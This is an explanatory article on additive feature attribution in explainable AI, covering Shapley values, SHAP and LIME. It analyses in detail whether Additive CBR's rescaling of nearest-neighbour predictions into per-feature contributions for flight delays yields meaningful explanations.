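# Rescaling a non-additive prediction into additive feature contributions, and whether the result is meaningful

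## What does it mean for feature contributions to add up to a prediction?

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes a list of features describing a case and returns a number. For example, it might predict a flight's delay in minutes from features such as the departure hour and the delay of the same aircraft on its previous leg. Many accurate predictors are too complicated to follow by hand, and the field of explainable AI studies how to describe the way their outputs depend on their inputs. One common description, called an additive attribution, gives each feature a number, called its contribution, so that the contributions sum to the prediction or to its difference from some reference prediction. If a predictor returns a delay of 24 minutes, an additive attribution might attribute 15 minutes to the late inbound aircraft, 6 to the weather and 3 to the departure hour.

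An additive attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by ranking features by how much they matter across all cases. A feature can be important globally but unimportant for a particular case, or the other way round (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). Even in a simple linear model, a feature's weight is the same for every case, but its contribution varies between cases because it also depends on the feature's value (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021, *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*).

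### Sums and products

The function f = 2a + 3b is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature. At a = 2 and b = 3 it returns 13, of which a contributes 4 and b contributes 9. The terms can also be curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) describes generalized additive models, in which each feature has its own curve that an analyst can plot to see what the feature does. Some of these models also contain a few terms that depend on two features, which need a two-dimensional map.

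At the same input, f = ab returns 6, but the formula doesn't determine how much of the 6 to attribute to a. Splits of 3 and 3, 2.4 and 3.6 (in proportion to a and b), and 6 and 0 all add up to the prediction.

Interactions between features are the obstacle to additivity. Under the standard definition, given by Friedman and Popescu (2008) in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, two features interact if the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. In the product ab, raising a from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output when b is 1, and 3 when b is 3. In the sum 2a + 3b, the same step adds 2 whatever b is. An additive attribution has no entry for a pair of features, so it must either assign their joint effect to the individual features or omit it.

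### The baseline and the additive form

Measuring a feature's contribution requires a baseline to compare with, which can be a reference input or an average over many inputs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by noting that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without that cause. The paper's baseline for an image classifier is a black image.

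The choice of baseline can change the contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the product of two features at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. Against the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct, but the first explains the change in output from (0, 0) and the second explains the change from (1, 0).

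Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put additive attributions into a common form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here g is a small stand-in model for one prediction of the real model f, and M is the number of features. Each zⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φⱼ is the contribution of feature j, and φ₀ is the value of g when every feature is absent, usually the prediction at the baseline.

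When every switch is on, g returns φ₀ plus all the contributions. If that total equals f(x), the model's prediction for the input x, the attribution satisfies completeness. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, game theorists call it efficiency, and Letzgus and colleagues also call it conservation. A method can have the form of g without being complete, because the form requires only that each feature have one number and that these numbers be added.

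Completeness matters most when people use the prediction as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit features. A customer may want to know how each feature contributed to the premium, and a list that accounts for only part of it doesn't fully answer that question. Letzgus and colleagues add that when contributions sum to a price or an energy, they can keep its unit, so a reader can interpret them as dollars or kilojoules.

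Methods differ in what the contributions add up to. Some split the whole prediction, f(x), while others split the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, and leave φ₀ out of the list of contributions. For f = 2a + 3b at (2, 3), the whole prediction of 13 splits into 4 and 9. Relative to the baseline (1, 1), where the function returns 5, the difference of 8 splits into 2 and 6. If the baseline prediction is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues note it is for many deep networks, the two totals are nearly equal and a reader can ignore the baseline. In regression, which predicts quantities such as prices and delays, zero is often an odd value to compare with.

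In an auction example from Letzgus and colleagues, each bidder's contribution depends on the reference price. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Relative to a price of zero, both bidders share responsibility for the 1,100, roughly half each. A seller who values the item at 1,000 wants to know where the extra 100 came from. All of it came from the first bidder, because the second offered less than 1,000.

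### The Shapley value

Even with a fixed baseline, the effect of an interaction can be split among features in more than one way. The best-known rule for splitting it comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as the player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. In explainable AI, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that feature, taken over all orders in which the features can be added.

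With two features there are only two orders. We can use f = ab again, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (1, 1). The output is 1 at the baseline and 6 at the input, so the difference to divide between the features is 5.

| Order | Outputs along the way | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 1, 2, 6 | 1 | 4 |
| b first, then a | 1, 3, 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | 2 | 3 |

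The Shapley values are 2 and 3. Their sum has to be 5 because the steps in each order lead from the baseline prediction to the actual one, and averaging over the orders preserves that total. For an additive function, the order makes no difference. With 2a + 3b, for example, feature a adds 2 and feature b adds 6 whichever comes first.

For M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

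where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, less its output when none are. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Shapley's theorem is that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once. The shares sum to the total; interchangeable players get equal shares; a player who never changes the payoff gets zero; and if one adds two games together, the shares add too. The cost is in the number of sets, which doubles with each extra feature. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at 15 or 20 features for most problems.

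Other complete rules exist, and they can disagree with the Shapley value even from the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope in each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. They compare it with the Shapley value on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

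### SHAP and LIME

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP applies the Shapley value to a model's predictions. Its φ₀ is the model's average prediction, and the contributions explain how the prediction for one case differs from that average. For a linear model with independent features, each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. (Lundberg and Lee state this result with φ₀ set to the model's intercept, but φ₀ and the contributions add up to the prediction only if φ₀ is the average prediction.) For other models they offer Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on many inputs with some features switched off and fits the form g to the results by weighted regression. The regression requires φ₀ and the contributions to add up exactly to the prediction, so SHAP guarantees completeness.

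SHAP does not settle what it means for a feature to be absent. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) built a toy hiring model that returns 1 for men and 0 for everyone else, ignoring whether the applicant is a good lifter. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the prediction is 0.1 above the average. SHAP's original definition fills in absent features by averaging over cases that match the present ones. This gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, even though the model never uses lifting. In practice, Kernel SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, which gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. Both pairs add up to 0.1, and both are Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) say in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless for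 attribution. A milder reading is that the theorem holds only after someone has decided how to treat absent features.

LIME also produces additive contributions, but it gets them by fitting a linear model. As described by Ribeiro and colleagues, it makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts of it, runs the original model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the input. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the outputs and uses the coefficients as the contributions. The linear model need not match the original model's prediction for the input being explained, so LIME does not guarantee completeness. *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush* (Ahmed, Barua and colleagues, 2022) applied SHAP and LIME to a model of take-off delays and tested them on 158,147 flights. SHAP's totals differed from the model's predictions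 by about 0.000003 minutes on average, and LIME's by 8.62 minutes. LIME's average difference was nearly as large as the model's own average error against the real delays, which was 9.22 minutes.

### How a weighted nearest-neighbour model predicts

SHAP and LIME treat the model as a black box. Some models are transparent enough that we might be able to explain them without these methods, and the nearest-neighbour model is a good candidate. It stores past cases with their known outcomes. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) describes how the model first finds the k stored cases most similar to the new one and then derives an answer from their outcomes. When the answer is a number, the simplest choice is the mean of those outcomes.

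The weighted version has a weight for each feature in the similarity measure. In the basic form that Cunningham and Delany give, the distance between a new case q and a stored case x is

d(q, x) = Σ w_f δ(q_f, x_f)

where the sum runs over the features, w_f is the weight of feature f, and δ measures how far apart the two cases are on that feature. For a category δ is 0 if the values match and 1 if they do not; for a number, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is the absolute difference.

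Suppose that a new flight has a previous-leg delay of 0.5 and a departure hour of 0.4, both on that scale, and that the weights are 0.8 for the delay and 0.2 for the hour. The memory holds four past flights:

| Past flight | Previous delay | Hour | Actual delay (minutes) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 12 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.32 |

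With k = 3, the neighbours are A, B and C, and the prediction is the mean of 12, 18 and 15, which is 15 minutes. Swapping the two weights replaces A with D and raises the prediction to 24.3 minutes.

The weights affect the prediction only by determining which past flights the model averages. The model never multiplies a feature by its weight and adds the product to the prediction. The prediction also doesn't change smoothly with the features. If the new flight's previous delay rises from 0.50 to 0.62, the neighbours and the prediction stay the same, but at 0.63, D replaces C and the prediction jumps to 23.3. The previous delay at which the prediction jumps depends on the departure hour, so the two features interact.

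Models of this kind are common in case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem using the solutions to similar past ones. Rudin and colleagues divide CBR into two main types: nearest-neighbour methods, and methods that compare a new case with a small set of learned prototypes. They trace CBR's appeal to the way people reason, as when an ornithologist identifies a bird by comparing it with known species. CBR systems often use a weighted distance, typically the Euclidean one, which squares the differences before adding them. According to Ahmed and colleagues, they use weights because similarity means different things in different fields. Having a single weight per feature also lets an expert correct the model by hand, for example by raising the weight on a late inbound aircraft if the model underweights it.

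We can explain such a model's prediction for the flight above by showing the three past flights and the two weights. But the weights are global, meaning they are the same for every flight, and the past flights don't show how the 15 minutes divide between features. An airline analyst who asks how many of those minutes come from the late inbound aircraft wants one number per feature, which the model never computed. Ahmed and colleagues' method, Additive CBR, produces these numbers after the prediction by multiplying each feature's value by its global weight and rescaling the results.

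## How does rescaling split a nearest-neighbour prediction among features?

Additive CBR divides a prediction among the features in proportion to each feature's value times its weight. Ahmed and colleagues introduced the method in their 2022 workshop paper on flight delays. Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), who include four of the same five researchers, set it out as an algorithm in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*. It has four steps:

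1. Train XGBoost on past flights. XGBoost is software that builds many decision trees in sequence, each one correcting errors that the earlier trees left. After training, it reports one importance number per feature for the whole model. These importances become the weights.
2. Predict the new flight's delay with a weighted nearest-neighbour model that uses those weights in its distance. The model finds the three closest past flights and averages their delays.
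3. Multiply each of the new flight's feature values by the feature's weight to get its raw score. Divide the prediction by the sum of the raw scores to get the scaling factor.
4. Multiply every raw score by the scaling factor. The results are the contributions.

For flight i with m features, the last two steps are

γᵢ = ŷᵢ / (xᵢ₁w₁ + xᵢ₂w₂ + … + xᵢₘwₘ)

φᵢⱼ = γᵢ xᵢⱼ wⱼ

where ŷᵢ is the prediction, xᵢⱼ is the flight's value on feature j, wⱼ is that feature's weight, γᵢ is the scaling factor and φᵢⱼ is the contribution. The weights are the same for every flight, but the scaling factor is different for each. (Islam and colleagues describe the last step as a dot product. A dot product would return a single number, and the output here is a list, so the multiplication has to go feature by feature.)

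### A worked example

Suppose the model uses two features, the delay on the aircraft's previous leg and the scheduled turnaround time, both in minutes, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Flight 1 has a previous delay of 30 minutes and a turnaround time of 60 minutes. Its three nearest neighbours left 12, 15 and 18 minutes late, so the prediction is 15 minutes. Multiplying each feature's value by its weight gives raw scores of 21 and 18. These sum to 39, so the scaling factor is 15/39, or about 0.385. Flight 2 has the same turnaround time but a previous delay of only 5 minutes, and its neighbours' delays average 6 minutes.

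| Flight | Feature | Value | Weight | Raw score | Contribution (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous delay | 30 | 0.7 | 21 | 8.1 |
| 1 | Turnaround | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | 6.9 |
| 2 | Previous delay | 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Turnaround | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | 5.0 |

The contributions sum to 15 for flight 1 and to 6 for flight 2. They equal the prediction in total because the scaling factor is the prediction divided by the sum of the raw scores. If a flight's raw scores sum to zero, the scaling factor doesn't exist.

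The neighbours' delays affect the total but not each feature's share of it. If flight 1's neighbours had left 36, 45 and 54 minutes late, the prediction would be 45 minutes and the contributions 24.2 and 20.8 minutes. The previous delay would still get 54% of the total, because its raw score is 54% of the raw scores' sum of 39.

The weights, however, both help select the neighbours and set the shares. If both weights were 0.5 and the same three flights were still the nearest, the prediction for flight 1 would remain 15 minutes, but the contributions would change to 5 and 10, making the turnaround the larger contributor.

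A feature's importance also doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction. A longer turnaround may well shorten the delay, because it gives the ground crew more time to absorb a late arrival. Additive CBR still gives turnaround a positive contribution of 6.9 minutes, because its value, its weight and the prediction are all positive. SHAP can give such a feature a negative contribution.

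### A misprint in the 2022 formula

The formula Ahmed and colleagues first published divided the prediction by a sum over all flights and all features. Their text instead described a separate multiplier for each flight, equal to the flight's prediction divided by the sum of that flight's products. Their corrected 2023 version removes the sum over flights, which they say was an error. Islam and colleagues' formula also sums over features only.

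The printed formula would break completeness. If the data contained only the two flights above, the formula would divide flight 1's 15 minutes by 60.5, the total of all four raw scores. The contributions would be 5.2 and 4.5, leaving more than 5 minutes unexplained. With the 158,147 flights in the 2022 test data, the contributions would be close to zero. The order of the features within a flight would stay the same, because the formula would still multiply all their raw scores by the same positive number.

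### Twin systems

The practice of training one model and then predicting with another comes from work on twin systems, which pair an opaque model with a case-based one. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, define a twin as two separate modules that run on the same data. The neural network makes the prediction, and the case-based module explains it by finding similar past cases. To link the two, the designer extracts feature weights from the network and uses them in the case-based module's similarity measure.

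Keane and Kenny's example is a network that predicts house prices accurately but doesn't show how it reached them. Its twin searches the same sales records for houses that are similar on the features the network relies on. A buyer can then see that similar houses sold for about the price the network predicts. This explanation depends on the extracted weights being faithful to the network; otherwise, the twin will retrieve houses that are similar in ways that don't affect the network's predictions.

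The idea is about two decades older than Additive CBR. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that describe true twins, covering 21 systems, the first from 1999. Much of the early work came from a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, which compared ways of extracting the weights. One of these, called sensitivity, sets a feature to zero in each training case and uses the average absolute change in the network's prediction as the feature's weight.

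Sensitivity gives global weights. The Korean group also tried local weights, which vary from case to case, and found that they worked much better. In 2005, Nugent and Cunningham proposed local weights that could explain an existing network. They fitted a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a case, much as LIME did a decade later, and used the coefficients to weight the search for similar cases.

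Ahmed and colleagues set out to build a twin for XGBoost, whose hundreds of trees are hard to follow for a single flight. XGBoost's feature importances are easy to transfer to a case-based model, and with these as weights, the case-based model predicted delays more accurately than XGBoost itself. They concluded that a twin was unnecessary here and that they could use the case-based model as the benchmark for explanations. Keane and Kenny's definition supports the first conclusion because it excludes systems in which one model only supplies weights that improve another model's predictions, and Additive CBR starts from such a system.

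The weights depend on which definition of feature importance is used. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists several, including the number of times the trees split on a feature and the average gain from those splits. A feature used for a hundred minor splits can rank first by number of splits but low by average gain. Neither Additive CBR paper specifies in its main text which definition produced the weights, though the choice can change both the neighbours and the shares.

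### Why the weights were not enough

Islam and colleagues call the case-based model without rescaling Global CBR. It offers past cases and global weights as explanations, but the weights are not comparable with SHAP's output. SHAP gives each flight its own list of contributions in minutes, while the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have no unit and are the same for every flight. In the example, the weights rank the previous delay above the turnaround for both flights. Additive CBR gives the turnaround the larger contribution for flight 2, because that aircraft was only 5 minutes late on its previous leg. Ahmed and colleagues needed contributions that could vary between flights because they wanted a benchmark for local explanations.

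Rescaling produces a list of contributions in the same format as SHAP's, but the contributions sum to a different total. SHAP's sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Islam and colleagues' formula for Additive CBR has no baseline term, so its contributions sum to the whole prediction. If the average prediction were 12 minutes, SHAP would divide only 3 of flight 1's 15 minutes. It might give 5 minutes to the previous delay and −2 to the turnaround, while Additive CBR would still give them 8.1 and 6.9 minutes respectively.

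### Categorical features

For a category such as the departure airport, the nearest-neighbour model only checks whether two flights match. Additive CBR multiplies the feature's value by its weight, so it needs a number for the airport. Neither paper's main text explains how categories become numbers. This affects much of the data, since only 17 of the 42 flight features are continuous.

Suppose the airport is a third feature in the example, with a weight of 0.1, and the data set identifies each airport by a code number. If flight 1's airport has code 5, its raw score is 0.5 and its contribution is 0.2 minutes. If the same airport has code 200, its raw score is 20 and its contribution is 5.1 minutes. With the weights held fixed, the renumbering doesn't change which flights match, so the neighbours and the prediction stay the same. The other two features' contributions therefore fall by a total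 of 4.9 minutes.

A common alternative gives each airport its own column, with 1 for flights from that airport and 0 for all other flights. This removes the arbitrary codes, but 1 is small next to values such as 30 and 60 minutes. With a weight of 0.1, the airport's column would contribute about two seconds to flight 1's delay. The columns for all the other airports would contribute nothing, whatever their weights.

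### One weight per feature

Additive CBR can work with models other than XGBoost. Islam and colleagues suggest any algorithm that produces an importance for each feature, such as a single decision tree or another tree ensemble. They also want the case-based model to be functionally equivalent to the original, meaning that it gives nearly the same predictions. Otherwise, the case-based model's contributions would be a poor standard for judging explanations of the original.

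They state that the method is not defined for models that learn an abstract representation of the data, such as neural networks. A network combines its inputs into new internal features, and a twin for a modern network compares cases on those features. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a design that multiplies each internal unit's activity by the strength of its connection to the predicted class, then looks for past cases with similar products. The search can find good examples, but none of its weights belongs to an input such as the previous delay, so Additive CBR would have no weight to multiply the 30 minutes by.

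The older sensitivity method gives one weight per input, even for a neural network, so the formula could be applied there. Functional equivalence is harder to achieve, because a single set of weights assumes that a feature matters equally everywhere in the data, which is often false for a network. Keane and Kenny report in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) that DeepLIFT, which computes new contributions for each prediction, produced the best weights in tests on both simple and image-recognition networks. Islam and colleagues leave an extension to neural networks for future work.

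### Which models can be rescaled?

Ahmed and colleagues were unsure whether their own benchmark was valid. They wrote that it was unclear whether Additive CBR meets the conservation principle, which requires contributions to preserve the prediction's total and unit. They called for a literature review to establish "which data models can be re-scaled into additive models" so that comparisons would be valid. They also asked whether weights in a case-based model are related to contributions in an additive one.

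They justified the benchmark partly by citing Lundberg and Lee's remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The remark fits a linear model well, because the terms of its sum are already contributions. A nearest-neighbour model is also simple, but it consists of stored cases and a similarity measure. Taken literally, the remark supports showing an analyst the three past flights and the weights, which is what Global CBR does.

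Rescaling works arithmetically for almost any model, because any raw scores with a nonzero sum can be scaled to add up to the prediction. If we replaced the weights in step 3 with arbitrary ones, 0.1 and 0.9, flight 1's 15 minutes would split into 0.8 and 14.2. An answer to Ahmed and colleagues' question must therefore depend on how a model uses its weights. Islam and colleagues argue that Additive CBR follows the model's reasoning because it uses the model's own parameters. It does use the same weights, but it applies them to the values of one flight, whereas the nearest-neighbour model applies them to differences between two flights.

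## Does adding up to the prediction make rescaled contributions meaningful?

Rescaled contributions add up to the prediction whatever the raw scores are. To prove this, let s₁, …, s_m be any raw scores with a sum S that isn't zero, and let T be any total. If the scaling factor is T/S, each contribution is

φⱼ = (T/S) sⱼ

and the contributions sum to (T/S) × S = T.

The proof doesn't depend on where the raw scores come from. For example, we could score each feature of flight 1 by the number of letters in its name. "Previous delay" has 13 letters and "turnaround" has 10, so the scaling factor is 15/23 and the contributions are 8.5 and 6.5 minutes. They sum to the prediction of 15, and they happen to be close to Additive CBR's 8.1 and 6.9.

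Letzgus and colleagues point out in a footnote that simple scaling lets any explanation method formally satisfy completeness, but the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect each feature's true contribution. Completeness is a single equation, so with 42 flight features, 41 of the contributions can take any values as long as the last one makes up the difference.

When contributions don't add up to the prediction, the gap can be informative. LIME's large gaps in the flight test by Ahmed and colleagues show that its linear models fitted poorly at the flights they were meant to explain. With Shapley values, a wrong total would point to an error in the calculation. Rescaling removes this check because it makes the total match the prediction even when the scores are wrong.

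### The prediction sets only the size and the sign

Dividing one contribution by another cancels the scaling factor:

φⱼ / φₖ = sⱼ / sₖ

This is why flight 1's previous delay kept its 54% share when the prediction rose from 15 minutes to 45. The stored delays contain most of a nearest-neighbour model's information about how features relate to lateness, but they affect the contributions only through their average over three flights.

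Rescaling gives odd results when a flight is predicted to leave early. If flight 1's neighbours had left 5 minutes early on average, the prediction would be −5 and the contributions −2.7 and −2.3. The late inbound aircraft would appear to have made the flight earlier. If the prediction were zero, every contribution would be zero, whereas a Shapley calculation could give +10 minutes for a late aircraft and −10 for a long turnaround.

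### Moving a feature's zero point

Subtracting 50 from every flight's turnaround time changes neither the differences between flights nor the feature's range, so the distances, the neighbours and the prediction all stay the same. The weights can stay the same too, because XGBoost's trees split the data at thresholds that can shift by the same 50.

Raw scores do change, because they use the values themselves. For example, an analyst might record turnaround as minutes above a 50-minute minimum, or record both features relative to typical values. The rows below show the effect for flight 1, with the weights kept at 0.7 and 0.3. The prediction is 15 minutes in every row.

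| Zero points (minutes) | Recorded values | Raw scores | Sum | Scaling factor | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 30, 60 | 21, 18 | 39 | 0.385 | 8.1, 6.9 |
| 0 and 50 | 30, 10 | 21, 3 | 24 | 0.625 | 13.1, 1.9 |
| 20 and 80 | 10, −20 | 7, −6 | 1 | 15 | 105, −90 |
| 20 and 90 | 10, −30 | 7, −9 | −2 | −7.5 | −52.5, 67.5 |

In the second row, the turnaround's raw score falls from 18 to 3. The contributions must still add up to 15, so the turnaround's contribution falls by 5 minutes and the previous delay's rises by 5, although the previous delay itself has not changed.

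The raw scores in the third row nearly cancel. Their sum is only 1, so the scaling factor is 15, and a 15-minute prediction splits into 105 minutes and −90 minutes. The contributions grow as the sum approaches zero.

In the last row, the sum is negative while the prediction is positive. The scaling factor is therefore negative, and every contribution has the opposite sign to its raw score. The order of the features is also reversed, so the previous delay has the larger raw score but the smaller contribution.

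Moving a zero point by one minute can cause this reversal. With the previous delay's zero point at 20 and the turnaround zero point at 83 minutes, the contributions are 1,050 and −1,035. Moving the turnaround zero point to 84 minutes changes them to −525 and 540.

Negative values can also occur without anyone moving a zero point. The influential features that Islam and colleagues list include differences between scheduled and actual turnaround times, which are negative for some flights if the data keep the sign. Standardising the features, a common step that gives each one a mean of zero, would make negative values routine. A typical flight would then have values near zero on most features, some positive and some negative.

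### Features with a value of zero

A feature whose value is zero always gets a contribution of zero, even if it had a large effect on the prediction, because its contribution is its value times a weight and a scaling factor. For example, if the inbound aircraft arrived exactly on time, the model will retrieve past flights whose aircraft also arrived on time, and these probably left with short delays. Additive CBR would still give the previous delay a contribution of zero and divide the whole prediction among the other features.

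This violates sensitivity, a condition that Sarpong and Commey list alongside completeness. Sensitivity requires a feature that changes the prediction to get a nonzero contribution. The result also depends on the choice of scale. A temperature of 0 °C gets a contribution of zero, but the same temperature recorded as 32 °F gets a nonzero one.

The zero of each feature's scale acts as an unstated baseline. For a linear model, Letzgus and colleagues write each contribution as wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ), where r is a reference input at which the model returns zero. Shifting a feature's scale doesn't change this contribution, because xⱼ and rⱼ shift by the same amount. Additive CBR leaves out rⱼ, which is equivalent to using a reference flight with every feature at zero. The method never checks what the model would predict for such a flight, which may not be possible, since no aircraft has a turnaround of zero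 minutes.

With an explicit reference flight, the contributions would no longer depend on the zero point, but the raw scores could still cancel. Suppose the reference flight has a previous delay of 20 minutes, a turnaround of 80 and a prediction of 12. The difference to explain is 3 minutes. The raw scores are 7 and −6, which sum to 1, so rescaling triples them to contributions of 21 and −18 minutes, wherever we put the zero points.

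Another option is to convert every feature to a scale from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in the data. With positive weights, the raw scores can't be negative, so they can't cancel. But the contributions would depend on the most extreme flights. If previous delays run from 0 to 200 minutes and turnarounds from 40 to 140, flight 1's values become 0.15 and 0.2, and its contributions are 9.5 and 5.5. Adding one flight with a previous delay of 600 minutes changes those contributions to 5.5 and 9.5, even if the same three neighbours remain the nearest.

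### Proportional and equal corrections

There is more than one way to make scores add up. Suppose three features have raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the total to explain is 10. Proportional sharing multiplies every score by the same factor, here 2, which gives 8, 2 and 0. An equal correction adds a third of the missing 5 to each score, which gives about 5.7, 2.7 and 1.7.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, use the equal correction. FastSHAP trains a neural network to estimate Shapley values in one step, which avoids running the original model on many sets of features. According to *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), FastSHAP's training objective is biased, so its estimates need a correction to reach the right total. The formula is

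φⱼ = sⱼ + (T − S)/m

where T is now the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Jethani and colleagues credit the rule to a 1998 paper by Ruiz and others, and they prove that it always brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values.

All lists that sum to T form a flat surface, which includes the true Shapley values. The equal correction moves the estimates to the nearest point on this surface, so by Pythagoras's theorem, their squared distance from the true values falls by (T − S)²/m. In the example, it falls by 25/3, or about 8.3, whatever the true values are.

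Proportional sharing has no such guarantee. If the true values are 5, 2 and 3, their squared distance from the raw scores is 11. The equal correction reduces this distance to 2.7, while proportional sharing increases it to 18. But if the true values are 8, 2 and 0, proportional sharing recovers them exactly and the equal correction does not.

Game theorists face the same choice with the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives equal weight to every set of other players. Banzhaf values need not sum to the total, so people who want a complete division normalise them. For example, a model that multiplies three features, ignores a fourth and has a baseline of zero outputs 1 when all four features equal 1. The Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which sum to 1/4 less than the output. Proportional normalisation gives 1/3 to each of the three features and nothing to the fourth,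 the same as the Shapley values. Splitting the gap equally among all four gives 5/16 to each of the three features and 1/16 to the fourth, which the model ignores.

The two rules preserve different properties of the raw scores:

| Property | Proportional sharing | Equal correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios between scores stay the same | Yes | No |
| Differences between scores stay the same | No | Yes |
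| A score of zero stays at zero | Yes | No, unless there is no gap |
| The order of the features stays the same | Only if the factor is positive | Yes |
| The rule works when the scores sum to zero | No | Yes |
| Adding two models adds their contributions, if their raw scores also add | No | Yes |
| Multiplying all scores by ten has no effect | Yes | No |

Suppose one model has raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 and a total of 10, and another has raw scores of 1, 4 and 0 and a total of 5. Proportional sharing gives contributions of 8, 2 and 0 for the first model and 1, 4 and 0 for the second, which add up to 9, 6 and 0. If we add the models first, the raw scores are 5, 5 and 0 and the total is 15, so proportional sharing gives 7.5, 7.5 and 0. The equal correction gives about 6.7, 6.7 and 1.7 whether we add the models before or after correcting.

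Proportional sharing makes sense for Additive CBR. Feature importances have meaning only relative to each other, so multiplying them all by ten shouldn't change the contributions. With the equal correction, flight 1's contributions would be 9 and 6 minutes with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but 22.5 and −7.5 minutes with weights of 7 and 3. FastSHAP doesn't have this problem, because its estimates are already in the unit of the prediction.

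Preserving zeros is less useful here than in the Banzhaf example. A Banzhaf value is zero for any feature the model ignores, whereas a zero in Additive CBR may reflect only the scale used to record the feature.

Letzgus and colleagues compared versions of both rules on explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through a neural network and divides it among the units of each layer. These explanations added up to the whole prediction, but the researchers wanted them to add up to the difference between the prediction and a chosen reference value. They either scaled all the contributions or subtracted an equal amount from each, then compared the results with Shapley values on five data sets. An error of 1 meant that a method did no better than random contributions scaled to the correct total.

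Scaling had errors between 0.21 and 0.83, depending on the data set and the reference value. Equal subtraction did far worse, with an error of 47 in one case. This is consistent with the guarantee above, which only compares the corrected list with the uncorrected one. Equal subtraction preserves the differences between contributions, and these are too large when the new total is much smaller than the old one. For example, reducing a total of 10 to 1 turns 8, 2 and 0 into 5, −1 and −3 by equal subtraction, but into 0.8, 0.2 and 0 by scaling.

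The experiment also shows that the error depends heavily on the scores being rescaled. The random lists and the scaled explanations all had the correct total, but their errors differed by up to a factor of five. Scaling did fairly well because it started from an explanation based on the network's calculations. Rewriting the network's last layers to build in the reference value, and then recalculating the explanation, reduced the error by a further 22% overall.

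### The conservation principle

Letzgus and colleagues argue for completeness, which they call conservation, by contrasting regression with classification. A classifier's output is often an abstract score, so people mostly use its explanations as heat maps or rankings, and the exact size of a contribution matters little. In regression, contributions can have the same unit as the prediction, so a reader can use them in further calculations, for example to set a price.

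Their chemistry example shows the benefit. They trained a network to predict the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms, then divided each prediction among the atoms and bonds. Because the contributions added up to an energy, the researchers could check them against the known fact that double bonds take more energy to break than single ones. Across 100 molecules, the average contribution rose with the strength of the bond. But when they measured energies from zero, the atoms received most of the total and obscured the bonds' contributions. These became clear only after the researchers chose a more suitable reference value.

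Additive CBR formally satisfies the principle. Islam and colleagues give this as a reason for using it and warn that standardising or normalising the data can easily break conservation.

However, the unit comes from the scaling factor, not from any relation between the features and the delay. In a linear model, each weight has its own unit. A weight on temperature might be in minutes of delay per degree, so multiplying it by a temperature gives minutes. Feature importances have no such units, so Additive CBR adds a quantity in minutes, weighted by one importance, to a quantity in degrees, weighted by another, and the sum has no physical meaning. The scaling factor then converts everything to minutes.

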